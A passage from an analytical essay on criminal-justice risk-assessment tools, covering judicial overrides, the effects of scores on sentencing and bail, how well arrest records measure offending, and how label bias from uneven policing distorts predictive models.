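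Leniency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tool was also a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.579, and even a machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built with many more inputs reached only 0.591. They attribute the low figures partly to how similar the defendants were, since all had been convicted of low-level nonviolent offences. Even a court that followed the tool exactly would have had only modest success in identifying the defendants who went on to commit felonies.

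### Is an override a mistake?

A judge who overrides a recommendation may have made a bad forecast, may know something that the records lack, or may be pursuing another goal. The sentence the judge imposes does not, by itself, show which. Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term *override problem* for working out when a judge should follow the algorithm. An algorithm has learned from far more cases than any judge has seen, but a judge can see facts about the case at hand that nobody entered in the data.

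Stevenson and Doleac tested whether Virginia's judges were using better information about risk. If so, their overrides should have at least partly matched the predictions of the richer machine-learning model. They found no such relationship, but judges were more lenient than the tool towards people who were young, female or unemployed. Stevenson and Doleac suggest reasons of mercy: the young are less to blame, a mother's imprisonment separates her from her children, and poverty may have driven the crime. Their test cannot rule out that judges noticed signs of low risk that no database contains, such as a supportive parent in the courtroom. But leniency towards the young fits a principle that courts have openly applied for generations.

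An override is not legitimate just because it follows a consistent pattern. In the *Online Appendix*, Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than other defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence before the same judge. No purpose of punishment justifies that gap. Since the two patterns are equally systematic in the data, one would have to judge them by the reasons that could justify them.

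An override may also reflect which alternatives to jail are available locally. *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews about low-level sentencing in Virginia, found that use of the score depended partly on whether the community had alternative programmes. A judge who agrees with the score may still send a low-risk person to jail because no treatment place is available. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, many with a sentence the two sides have already negotiated, so some apparent overrides by judges reflect deals made by prosecutors.

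Another approach is to see how the overridden cases turned out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study in which Angelova and colleagues examined 62 bail judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. This is good evidence that some overrides reflect skill and others error, but it comes from bail, where the forecast is close to the legal test. At sentencing, the same method would count leniency towards the 19-year-old as a mistake if the defendant reoffended.

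Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report a 2024 analysis of New York bail data by Rambachan, which makes weaker assumptions about what judges want. It still found that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic prediction errors. Replacing those judges' decisions with an algorithm's where they erred was an improvement. The results of replacing every human decision were ambiguous because they depended on the assumed policy preferences. So neither different goals nor prediction errors alone can explain all of the disagreement between judges and algorithms.

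This mixture of goals and errors is a further obstacle to preference learning, which tries to infer judges' values from their past decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues explain in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that what experts do on a given day can differ from their considered judgment, and that a model trained on their behaviour learns both the judgment and the departures from it. Radiologists, for example, may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after upset defeats of the state university's football team. An analyst who treated those sentences as a pure record of values would mistake the effect of the defeats for the judges' views on proper punishment.

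Written reasons would help to show whether a judge's decision to reject a recommendation reflects the judge's values or a lapse. Virginia requires them when a judge departs from the sentencing guidelines, but a diversion recommendation only widens the range of sentences that comply. A judge who ignores the recommendation and imposes the usual jail term therefore does not have to explain why.

### What a score does to a decision

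The most rigorous test of a risk tool in court is a randomised trial of the PSA, in which the judge received the assessment in some cases but not in others. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and when the judge had the PSA, decisions matched its recommendation 70 percent of the time. The two groups of cases did not differ significantly in how often the court was too lenient with people who reoffended or too harsh with people who did not.

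An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), used the trial's preliminary data to compare the judge's decisions with the recommendations. The judge's decisions were better unless a bad outcome, such as a new crime, counted as much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision, and no trial can determine how much worse it should count. For example, if a defendant has a 20 percent chance of committing a new crime and cash bail would certainly prevent it, bail is four times as likely to be needless as to prevent a crime. It is then worth imposing only if the crime counts as more than four times as bad as needless bail.

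Other studies also find small effects. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found modest reductions in incarceration and reoffending after the adoption of risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In a laboratory experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their own prediction in only 7 percent of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most a modest effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is little sign that judges rely on them too heavily.

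Evidence from Kentucky suggests that a recommendation can affect judges' decisions much more than a risk score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright examines a change there in June 2011. Judges already received a risk level of low, moderate or high for each defendant during a short phone call with a court officer. A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90 percent of cases. The law gave judges no new information about any defendant, and they could depart from the recommendation by saying a few words. Yet the recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 50 percent.

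Albright's explanation is that judges could point to the official recommendation if someone they released committed a serious crime and the public blamed them. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders may have worked similarly. The state designed it to permit longer sentences for high scorers, but Stevenson and Doleac found that after it was introduced, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and received sentences about 24 percent shorter. Several judges told them that a low score made leniency easier to defend. If this is right, judges also weigh their fear of blame, which no theory of punishment recognises, and a tool can change their decisions by reducing that fear even if it doesn't improve their forecasts.

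A score may also change which of a judge's goals seems most important. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases, some with an estimate of the defendant's risk. The estimate reduced the probability of incarceration from 59.5 to 44.4 percent for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8 to 61.2 percent for relatively poor ones. Judges without a score may have seen poverty as a reason for less blame, while those with a score saw it as a sign of danger. If so, the score increased the weight *a* at the expense of *b*. Stevenson and Doleac, who cite a similar result, suggest that scores may instead trigger negative stereotypes about poor people.

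Judges may not notice such shifts. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of eight judges who use the PSA, even those who claimed to focus on the details of the case said they reviewed the scores before deciding and often deferred to them. Eight people are too few to show how common this is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to recommendations as a larger share of cases carries one. If real judges behave this way, a trial that withholds the score in many cases could underestimate the effect of providing it in every case.

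### High risk and high benefit are different things

Even if a court cared only about preventing missed hearings and new crimes, ranking defendants by risk could direct help to the wrong people. Suppose a county can offer some defendants a lift to court. People like C avoid court on purpose, while people like D miss hearings because they have no car.

| | Misses court without a lift | Misses court with a lift | Reduction |
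|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| D | 25% | 10% | 15 points |

A risk tool ranks C first, but 100 lifts would prevent about two missed hearings among people like C, compared with 15 among people like D. The county needs to predict the last column, which is the difference between a defendant's outcome with a lift and without one. Each defendant experiences only one of these outcomes, so ordinary training data records only one per person and cannot provide the difference without further assumptions or an experiment.

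*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes this its first objection to decision-making by prediction. Kleinberg and others had argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying one has no effect on the rain, so a good forecast is enough to make the decision. Wang and colleagues reply that such problems are rare, and that they found none in their analysis.

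Pretrial detention comes close to being one, because it removes all of the risk that a tool predicts. But that holds only if the alternative is release without any help. If a lift to court would cut D's chance of missing a hearing from 25 to 10 percent, detention would reduce it by only another 10 percentage points, while harming D far more. Wang and colleagues argue that predictive tools steer attention towards incapacitation in this way, because it is easier to express as a prediction problem than rehabilitation or practical help.

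Interventions can also change what people do later. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail can itself increase reoffending. Evidence from Virginia suggests that jail and prison can reduce it. People just above the tool's cut-off were more likely to be incarcerated than people just below it, so Stevenson and Doleac could estimate the effect of incarceration itself. Those just above were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, and still 6 points less likely after seven. The finding applies only to nonviolent offenders near the cut-off and may not hold for those with much higher scores. Stevenson and Doleac reached it by comparing similar people whom the courts treated differently, which a risk score does not do.

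A risk estimate can hide the benefit of an existing intervention. Wang and colleagues describe a medical algorithm that learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of returning to hospital. Their risk was lower because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A pretrial tool could similarly give low scores to defendants who did well only because they had close support. If a court withdrew that support because of the low scores, it would raise their risk.

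### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then using the prediction to make decisions about that individual. They identified 47 likely examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS as the example of pretrial risk prediction. Besides the gap between prediction and intervention, they object that developers use poor proxies, that the training data differ from the people the tool scores, and that social outcomes are hard to predict. They also object that errors are unequal between groups, that means of appeal are weak, and that people try to game the system.

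They imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a forecast of each applicant's accident risk, to show what an accurate prediction can leave out. Accidents fall at first and more teenagers get licences. But the forecast favours wealthier neighbourhoods, families cannot plan because they don't know when a child will qualify, and rejected applicants have no explanation they can contest. Fairness between neighbourhoods and the ability to plan are omitted payoffs, and an age limit, though crude, protects both better.

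Wang and colleagues argue that developers cannot easily redesign these systems to fix the problems without losing what makes prediction attractive. Experiments to measure the effects of interventions might take years, and the staff time needed for thorough appeals would cancel much of the saving. They conclude that such systems are presumptively illegitimate, meaning that developers should have to justify them before anyone uses them.

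Few risk tools in criminal justice use machine learning, so most don't strictly meet this definition, but the objections also apply to points systems. A stronger reply is that judges make predictions with or without a tool, and their predictions are inconsistent and sometimes biased. Ludwig and Mullainathan blame careless design for most of the failures so far and think a flawed algorithm is easier to fix than a flawed judge. Their view supports building better tools, but it doesn't justify letting a tool decide what people deserve.

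A more modest defence is that a prediction can inform one part of a decision, if it is clearly labelled as covering only that part. A score sheet might give the chance of a felony conviction within three years, with a note that the figure covers neither blame nor the likely effect of any programme. The judge would then weigh everything else relevant to the decision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a human decision-maker may use a score as one of several factors, and accept that their critique applies less strongly the further a system is from their definition.

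Virginia's form does not meet that standard. The front sheet gives a recommendation about punishment, the exact score is on a later page, and the form gives no probability of reconviction. A judge who wants to consider both risk and desert has only a rank and a recommendation that already reflects someone else's view of how low the risk must be. The PSA's three separate scores are easier to use as one factor among several, although the local grid then turns them into a recommendation too.

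Better labelling may not be enough. In the experiment with affluent and poor defendants, a risk estimate changed sentences in opposite directions for the two groups, so a score that is meant to inform one part of a decision can alter how a judge sees the rest. A county could test for this by giving judges the same cases with differently worded score sheets. Labelling also does not answer the objection about poor proxies, because a judge who knows exactly what a score predicts still needs to know how well the recorded outcome reflects what people did.

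## How well does an arrest record measure offending?

An offence leads to an arrest only if someone notices it and tells the police, who must then record it, identify a suspect and find that person. A conviction also requires a prosecutor to bring charges and a court to find the defendant guilty. If any of these steps fails, the offender's record looks the same as that of someone who did nothing.

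### From an offence to an arrest

Some offences have no victim to report them. A drug sale usually has a willing buyer and seller, so it tends to enter the record only when police look for it.

The main US evidence on how often crimes with a victim are reported comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people aged 12 or over about crimes they have experienced, whether or not the police know. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates from this survey that the police learned of 48 percent of violent victimizations and 30 percent of property victimizations. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisal, doubt that the police would help, or consider the matter private or trivial.

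Police *clear* an offence when they arrest someone for it, or when they identify a suspect but cannot make an arrest for a reason outside their control, such as the suspect's death. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4 percent of reported violent crimes and 17.4 percent of reported property crimes in 2025. The FBI's violent category excludes simple assault, which involves no weapon or serious injury. About 60 percent of the remaining violent crimes reach the police. Multiplying the reporting and clearance rates suggests that police clear about 29 of every 100 serious violent crimes and 5 of every 100 property crimes.

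Drug Policy Facts' *Clearance Rates For US Law Enforcement* reproduces the FBI's 2022 rates for individual offences, which allow the same rough calculation for each:

| Offence | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 | Reported offences cleared, 2022 | Chance that an offence is cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% | 41% | 24–29% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% | 23% | 10–17% |
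| Rape | 46% | 24% | 26% | 6–12% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% | 9% | 7% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% | 13% | 5% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% | 12% | 3% |

The survey and the FBI define some of these offences differently. For example, the survey's rape figure includes other sexual assaults, and its theft figure covers only thefts from people and households. Even so, an aggravated assault seems to be about eight times as likely as an ordinary theft to be cleared. The table omits murder because the survey relies on interviews with victims. Police cleared 52 percent of murders in 2022, and Jeff Asher's *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* describes a surge in that rate since then.

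Some of these rates are unstable. Reporting of robbery appears to have risen from 42 to 73 percent in a single year, while reporting of rape fell by almost half. The 2024 figures come from half the usual sample, so the true changes may be smaller. Clearance rates also rose between 2022 and 2025, from 36.7 to 47.4 percent for violent crime and from 12.1 to 17.4 percent for property crime. If people released in 2022 and people released in 2025 had offended at the same rate, more of the 2025 group would probably have been rearrested.

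The clearance rate is a crude statistic. The CSG Justice Center's *How State Policymakers Can Increase Violent Crime Solve Rates* explains that it divides the cases police close in a year by the crimes reported that year, even if some of the closed cases are older. According to New York City Council figures for 2024, police cleared 46 percent of murders in the quarter in which they received the complaint, but the rate was 82 percent when the count included older cases closed in that quarter.

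Where a crime happens and who the victim is also affect the arrest record. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, police learned of 51 percent of violent victimizations of rural residents in 2020–2023, but only 38 percent of those of urban residents. The CSG Justice Center found that killings of Black people between 2020 and 2024 were 25 percentage points less likely to be solved than killings of White people.

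Even the survey is an imperfect benchmark. In 2024, a random half of the sample answered a redesigned questionnaire. Truman and Tapp (2026) report in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* that the new questionnaire produced an estimate of 8.2 million violent victimizations, while the old one produced 6.7 million. The estimates for rape and sexual assault were about 911,000 and 561,000, respectively. Sampling error may account for part of the gap, but the questions evidently affect how much crime the survey finds.

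A risk tool's label describes a person, who may commit many offences, so the chance that the person is arrested depends on the number of offences as well as the chance of arrest for each. If each offence independently has a chance *q* of leading to arrest, someone who commits *n* offences has a chance of 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ of at least one arrest. With *q* at 5 percent, roughly the figure for burglary, that chance is 5 percent for a person who commits one burglary and 64 percent for a person who commits 20. An arrest record is therefore much more likely to identify a persistent burglar than an occasional one.

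However, persistent offenders may be better at avoiding arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites research on a small group who commit more than 100 crimes a year and face a low chance of arrest for each. If that chance were 1 percent, someone who committed 100 crimes would have a 63 percent chance of at least one arrest, but most of their offences would never appear in the record.

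### Arrests without an offence

Police also arrest innocent people, for example when a witness identifies the wrong person. The number of dropped charges is not a reliable measure of these wrongful arrests, because a prosecutor may drop a case against a guilty person when the victim will not testify, and an innocent person may plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of arrests even for the most serious offences, but they had no data to identify which arrests were wrongful.

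Even a low rate of mistaken arrests can matter, because people who do not offend are often the larger group. Suppose a county releases 1,000 people, of whom 300 commit an offence and 700 do not. Police arrest 90 of the 300 and mistakenly arrest 14 (2 percent) of the 700, so about 13 percent of those arrested are innocent. In a neighbouring county with the same amount of crime, officers stop people more often and mistakenly arrest 6 percent of those who do not offend. If they also arrest 90 offenders, the innocent share rises to 32 percent.

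### Drug sales and speeding

To separate offending from enforcement, researchers need a measure of behaviour that does not come from the police. Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006), in *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, built one for drug delivery in Seattle. They surveyed clients of a needle exchange about the people who supplied their drugs, and observed two outdoor drug markets. Most of the people who delivered heroin, methamphetamine, powder cocaine and ecstasy were White. Black people were a majority only among those who delivered crack. Yet 64 percent of the people arrested for delivering any of these five drugs were Black.

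Crack accounted for about a third of the transactions but about three quarters of the arrests. Beckett and colleagues attribute the racial disparity to the police's focus on crack, on outdoor sales and on racially mixed areas downtown. They found that neither crime rates nor complaints from residents explained these priorities. Clients of a needle exchange are not typical of all drug buyers, so the estimated racial mix of sellers is uncertain, particularly for drugs that people rarely inject. But the estimate would have to be very wrong to explain a gap this large.

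Speeding is easier to measure. Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Traffic Enforcement with Large-Scale Telematics Data*, used second-by-second driving speeds from the phones of hundreds of thousands of people in 10 large US cities. The time drivers spent speeding had almost no correlation with a neighbourhood's racial makeup. Enforcement, however, was often concentrated in small areas, which were mainly non-White in some cities and mainly White in others. After adjustment for actual speeding, enforcement across the 10 cities was moderately more concentrated in non-White neighbourhoods. The study compares neighbourhoods, so it cannot show whether an officer treats two drivers on the same road differently, and most speeding stops do not end in an arrest. It does show that enforcement can vary greatly between places where people speed about the same amount.

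### The case for using violent arrests

Defenders of risk tools can accept all this and still argue that arrests for violence are different. Fogliato and colleagues set out three arguments for this view:

- The racial mix of violent offenders whom victims describe in surveys roughly matches the racial mix of people arrested for violence.
- Among violent crimes known to the police, several studies have found that Black offenders are less likely than White offenders to be arrested, which is the opposite of what one would expect if police bias were inflating Black arrest rates.
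- Officers have far less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a stabbing than for a bag of cannabis.

Some researchers have therefore treated violent arrests as the least biased measure available, and have used them to check whether tools are fair.

Fogliato and colleagues tested this with the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), through which police agencies send the FBI details of each crime they know about. The researchers used violent incidents from 2007 to 2016 in the 16 states that submitted all their crime data through NIBRS in 2014. They included only incidents with one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White, and dropped cases that police had closed by exceptional means. This left about 3.5 million incidents. More than three quarters were simple assaults, and only 9,181 were murders.

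An incident can show an offender's race even if police never make an arrest, because victims or witnesses may describe the person. That makes it possible to compare the share of incidents that ended in an arrest:

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
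| All five | 56% | 42% |

White offenders had the higher arrest rate for every offence, although the gap was small for murder and rape.

### Place explains much of the gap

In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In Nashville and its surroundings, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But when the two areas are combined, the arrest rate is 15 percentage points higher for White offenders, because so many of the Black offenders were in Memphis, where arrests were less common. Statisticians call this distortion *Simpson's paradox*.

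Detroit has a similar effect in Michigan. It accounted for 36 percent of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders but 2 percent of those by White offenders. The arrest rate was 20 percent in the city and 43 percent elsewhere. If police in each place arrested Black and White offenders at the same rate, the statewide rate would be 0.36 × 20 + 0.64 × 43, or about 35 percent, for Black offenders and 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 43, or about 43 percent, for White offenders. The gap would be about 8 points, more than half of the 14 points that Fogliato and colleagues observed in the state.

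The likelihood that a crime led to an arrest varied more by state than by race. Fewer than 35 percent of simple assaults in Arkansas led to an arrest, compared with 79 percent in Delaware and 82 percent in Vermont. Across the 16 states, the average racial gap within a state was 6 percentage points for simple and aggravated assault, 11 for robbery, and 2 for rape and murder. Some of the gap remained within individual police agencies.

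Agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to make arrests in a smaller share of cases. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, and most crimes by Black offenders have Black victims. Or residents of heavily policed Black neighbourhoods may trust the police less and be less willing to help them. The data contain little about cooperation, so they can't show which matters more. A third possibility is that agencies record crimes differently. An agency that files a report only when it makes an arrest would appear to make an arrest in almost every case.

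### No single effect of race

Fogliato and colleagues then used logistic regression to compare incidents with similar recorded circumstances, such as the presence of a weapon, the victim's injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. The odds of arrest were about 27 percent higher for White robbers than for Black robbers, but only 3 to 4 percent higher for White people who committed assaults than for Black people who did. The differences for rape and murder were not statistically significant.

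They did not trust these estimates, however, because the estimates changed when some kinds of incident were given more weight than others. If a regression model is correct, its estimates should stay roughly the same under such reweighting. When the victim was White, White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested, but this association was weaker or even reversed when the victim was Black. It also depended on the offender's age and on the racial mix of offenders in the area. No single number describes how race affects arrest, and none of the estimates can support a causal conclusion.

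Earlier findings also conflict. In a study described by Fogliato and colleagues, Lantz and Wenger examined violent incidents with any number of offenders and found that arrest was less likely overall when the offender was Black. But when Black and White people offended together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. The second comparison holds the victim, place and police agency constant, which suggests that the overall pattern reflects differences between incidents that the data do not capture. People who offend in racially mixed groups may be unusual, though, so the result doesn't prove that police everywhere favour White offenders.

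The database has other weaknesses. It covers only crimes known to the police, so its arrest rates are probably higher than the rates for all violent crime. When Fogliato and colleagues included every incident in the 16 states, the arrest rate for murder was 58 percent. The data seem to leave out reports that police dismissed as unfounded, and mostly count Hispanic people as White. They have no identifiers for offenders, so researchers can't tell whether ten assaults were committed by ten people or one.

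### How far the defence holds

The defence is strongest for murder, where most incidents lead to an arrest and the racial gap is small. But so few released people commit murder that a tool can hardly be trained on it alone. Rape also has a small racial gap, but three quarters of the incidents known to police did not lead to an arrest, so an arrest label can miss most offenders in both groups even if it is about equally incomplete for each. Robbery has a low arrest rate and a large racial gap.

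The match between victims' descriptions and arrests is evidence, but only about averages, and errors at different stages can cancel out. Fogliato and colleagues note that crimes with Black victims are generally more likely to be reported to the police. In the 16 states, the arrest rate was a third higher for White offenders than for Black offenders. If crimes by Black offenders were a third more likely to be reported, the overall chance of arrest would be the same for both groups. That chance would still be about twice as high in Nashville as in Memphis, assuming equal reporting in the two cities.

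The lower arrest rate for Black offenders is a good reason to doubt that police bias explains the high share of Black people among those arrested for violence. But it is also a sign that the measure is uneven, because assaults and robberies by Black offenders are less likely to enter the record. Police may have less discretion over arrests for violence in general, but the range from under 35 to 82 percent for simple assault suggests that much still depends on the agency or on state law. Some jurisdictions, for instance, require an arrest when police receive a report of violence between partners.

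Violent arrests are therefore probably a better guide to offending than drug arrests, but how much better depends on which offenses count as violent. Counting only serious felonies excludes the simple assaults that dominated the 16-state data. A label that covers any arrest may combine errors in opposite directions. If the Seattle pattern is common, drug arrests exaggerate the share of offending by Black people, while arrests for assault and robbery may understate it. The net error would then depend on the local mix of arrests and could differ between two cities that use the same tool.

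How much these errors affect actual tools is still largely unknown. There is good evidence of racial differences in arrests for drug and traffic offences that differences in behaviour do not explain, but the evidence on violence is mixed. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) review the extensive research on race and arrest and describe several ways in which biased records could bias a tool. But they found little research that had tried to measure the resulting bias. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) made one attempt, developing a method that estimates how many unobserved offences lie behind the arrests in the data.

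### Convictions and returns to prison

A conviction label excludes some false arrests, which is one reason Singh and Castillo preferred court outcomes for Catalonia's prison tool. But a conviction normally begins with an arrest or a summons, so the label misses everyone the police never identified. It also omits guilty people whose cases collapse. If police arrest 30 of 100 offenders and courts convict 18 of them, an arrest label misses 70 offenders and a conviction label misses 82.

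Convictions also depend on the decisions of prosecutors, defence lawyers and witnesses. One prosecutor may dismiss minor drug cases while another in the next county pursues them, so two people who did the same thing can get different labels. Plea bargaining also affects which offence is recorded. If a defendant accused of robbery pleads guilty to theft, a tool trained on violent convictions will treat the case as nonviolent.

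Reincarceration is an even less direct measure of offending, because it also depends on the sentence. Judges usually punish people with longer records more severely, so someone with several earlier arrests and convictions is more likely to be imprisoned than a first offender for the same new offence. A tool that uses criminal history to predict reincarceration is therefore partly predicting how judges respond to a record, even though it seems to predict behaviour. Sentencing can also add racial disparities, such as the gap between Black and other defendants in Virginia. If the label includes returns to prison for technical violations, it also depends on how closely parole officers watch each person and how readily they report a missed appointment.

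## What does a model learn when its label is wrong?

A model trained on arrest records learns to predict arrests. It may still rank people correctly by their chance of offending, even if police miss most offences, as long as everyone who offends is about equally likely to be caught. But if the chance of arrest depends on one of the model's inputs, such as neighbourhood, the model will give higher risk scores to people who are more heavily policed.

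### When errors only add noise

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a formula that links a recorded outcome to the true one. For arrests, it is:

*r* = *d* × *p* + *m* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is a person's chance of offending and *r* is their chance of arrest. Police arrest a share *d* of people who offend and mistakenly arrest a share *m* of people who do not.

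In a county where everyone who offends has a 30 percent chance of arrest (*d*) and everyone who doesn't has a 2 percent chance (*m*), someone with a 50 percent chance of offending has a 16 percent chance of arrest, and someone with a 20 percent chance of offending has a 7.6 percent chance of arrest. Both figures greatly underestimate the chance of offending, but they are in the right order. The order holds whenever *d* is greater than *m* and both are the same for everyone. Errors of this kind mostly add noise, so the model needs more cases to find the same pattern.

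*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data in which only some of the true cases are labeled. Medical records, for example, list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones they have missed. If every true case has the same chance of being recorded, and an analyst knows that chance, they can divide a model's predicted probability that a case is recorded by it to get the probability that the case is true. But the chance often varies. Whether a sick person sees a doctor depends partly on their income, so the recorded cases are a biased sample of the sick.

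Some uneven errors don't change the order in which a model ranks people by risk. If police catch a larger share of high-risk people only because those people offend more often, the scores just exaggerate the gap between high and low risk. The ranking can be wrong when two people with the same true risk have different chances of arrest.

### Two areas with the same behaviour

Suppose areas H and L each have 1,000 residents. In both, half the residents offend with probability 0.8 in each period and half with probability 0.2. An offence leads to arrest with probability 0.5 in H, where policing is heavy, and 0.1 in L. For simplicity, assume that nobody offends more than once per period and police never arrest an innocent person.

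In the first period, police in H arrest 200 of the 500 frequent offenders and 50 of the 500 occasional ones. Of the 750 people with no arrest, 300 are frequent offenders. The average chance that someone in this group offends in the next period is (300 × 0.8 + 450 × 0.2) / 750, or 44 percent. Police in L arrest only 40 frequent and 10 occasional offenders, so 460 of the 950 people with no arrest are frequent offenders, and the average chance is about 49 percent. A clean record is slightly better evidence of good behaviour in H because police there are more likely to arrest an offender.

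| Area and record | People | Chance of a future offence | Chance of a future arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, prior arrest | 250 | 68% | 34% |
| H, no prior arrest | 750 | 44% | 22% |
| L, prior arrest | 50 | 68% | 6.8% |
| L, no prior arrest | 950 | 49% | 4.9% |

A model that predicts arrest from a person's record and area reproduces the last column. Among people with no prior arrest, it scores those in area H more than four times as high as those in area L, although people in H are less likely to offend. It also scores someone in H with no prior arrest more than three times as high as someone in L with one, although the person in L is 24 percentage points more likely to offend.

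Without the area, the model can use only the arrest record. It assigns a risk of 29 percent to people with a prior arrest and 12 percent to everyone else, which ranks the two groups correctly. But a developer who tests both versions against future arrests will prefer the one with the area, because adding the area raises the AUC from 0.59 to 0.72. For future offences, which the developer cannot see, adding the area lowers the AUC from 0.55 to 0.53.

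A cut-off can magnify the error. If the county flags anyone with a score above 15 percent, the model that uses area as an input flags everyone in H and nobody in L, even though the two areas have the same amount of crime. Similarly, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found racial bias in the COMPAS data and report that common models such as logistic regression made it worse.

### Biased policing can push scores either way

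Biased policing does not always produce a model with the same bias. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that the direction of the model's bias depends on the label and on which cases the analyst includes. Their main example is police searches for contraband.

Suppose 10 percent of Black pedestrians and 10 percent of White pedestrians carry contraband. In each group, a fifth of pedestrians behave suspiciously, which officers notice but do not record, and 40 percent of those pedestrians carry contraband. Officers search White pedestrians only if they seem suspicious, but they search every Black pedestrian. They therefore find contraband on 40 percent of the White pedestrians they search and 10 percent of the Black pedestrians. A model trained only on these searches will rate White pedestrians as riskier, an effect Rambachan and Roth call *bias reversal*.

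Suppose the analyst includes everyone and records people whom officers never searched as carrying nothing. The recorded rate falls to 8 percent for White pedestrians and stays at 10 percent for Black pedestrians, so the model inherits the officers' bias. The same happens if the analyst trains the model to predict whom officers will search. Arrest labels in risk tools resemble the version that includes everyone, because they count undetected offenders as non-offenders.

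Rambachan and Roth assume that a search accurately shows whether someone has contraband. Their reversal result therefore does not cover cases where officers plant evidence on members of one group or ignore contraband they find on members of another.

### When leaving out an input helps

The two-area example goes against the common machine-learning rule of giving a model all available information. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves a theorem about when that rule fails.

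Let *Y* be the true outcome, such as a new offence, and *Y′* the recorded one, such as a new arrest. A simple model predicts *Y′* from a set of inputs *X*. A complex model predicts it from *X* and a further input *Z*, here the neighbourhood. Both are the best possible predictors of *Y′* under squared error. The theorem compares their average squared errors when they serve as predictions of *Y*:

complex model's error − simple model's error = *V* − 2*C*

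*V* is how much *Z* reduces the unexplained variation in the recorded outcome, so it cannot be negative. *C* is the average covariance between the complex model's scores and the true outcome among people with the same *X*. It is positive if, among people with the same arrest record, those with higher scores tend to offend more.

If *C* is negative, the complex model is worse at predicting the true outcome because *Z* moves the scores in the wrong direction. It is also worse if *C* is positive but less than half of *V*, because *Z* spreads the scores out more than the small gain in information justifies. In the two-area example, *V* is about 0.0077 and *C* is about −0.0018, so adding the area to the model raises the squared error by about 0.011, from 0.367 to 0.378.

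The formula also shows why the usual rule works when the label is accurate. *C* then equals *V*, so the difference is −*V* and an extra input can only help. In their supplement, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the rule also holds if the only difference between the recorded and true outcomes is noise independent of the inputs.

A corollary gives a simpler test for a single input, *Z*, that enters the score linearly. If, among people with the same values of *X*, *Z* is correlated positively with the recorded outcome and negatively with the true one, or the other way round, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome. The same is true if *Z* has no correlation with the true outcome on average but still affects the score. An analyst can measure the correlation with arrests, but the correlation with offending depends on unrecorded behaviour, so more arrest data cannot settle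 whether the neighbourhood belongs in the model.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial population in which arrests depend on both behaviour and the level of policing. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the simple model performs better because, as in the two-area example, it takes fewer offences to build up a given arrest record where policing is heavy. The simple model can also perform better when behaviour differs between neighbourhoods. With the values they chose for the other links in the population, the formulas in the supplement imply that it does so until the correlation between neighbourhood and behaviour reaches about 0.38.

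### A simulation with felony cases

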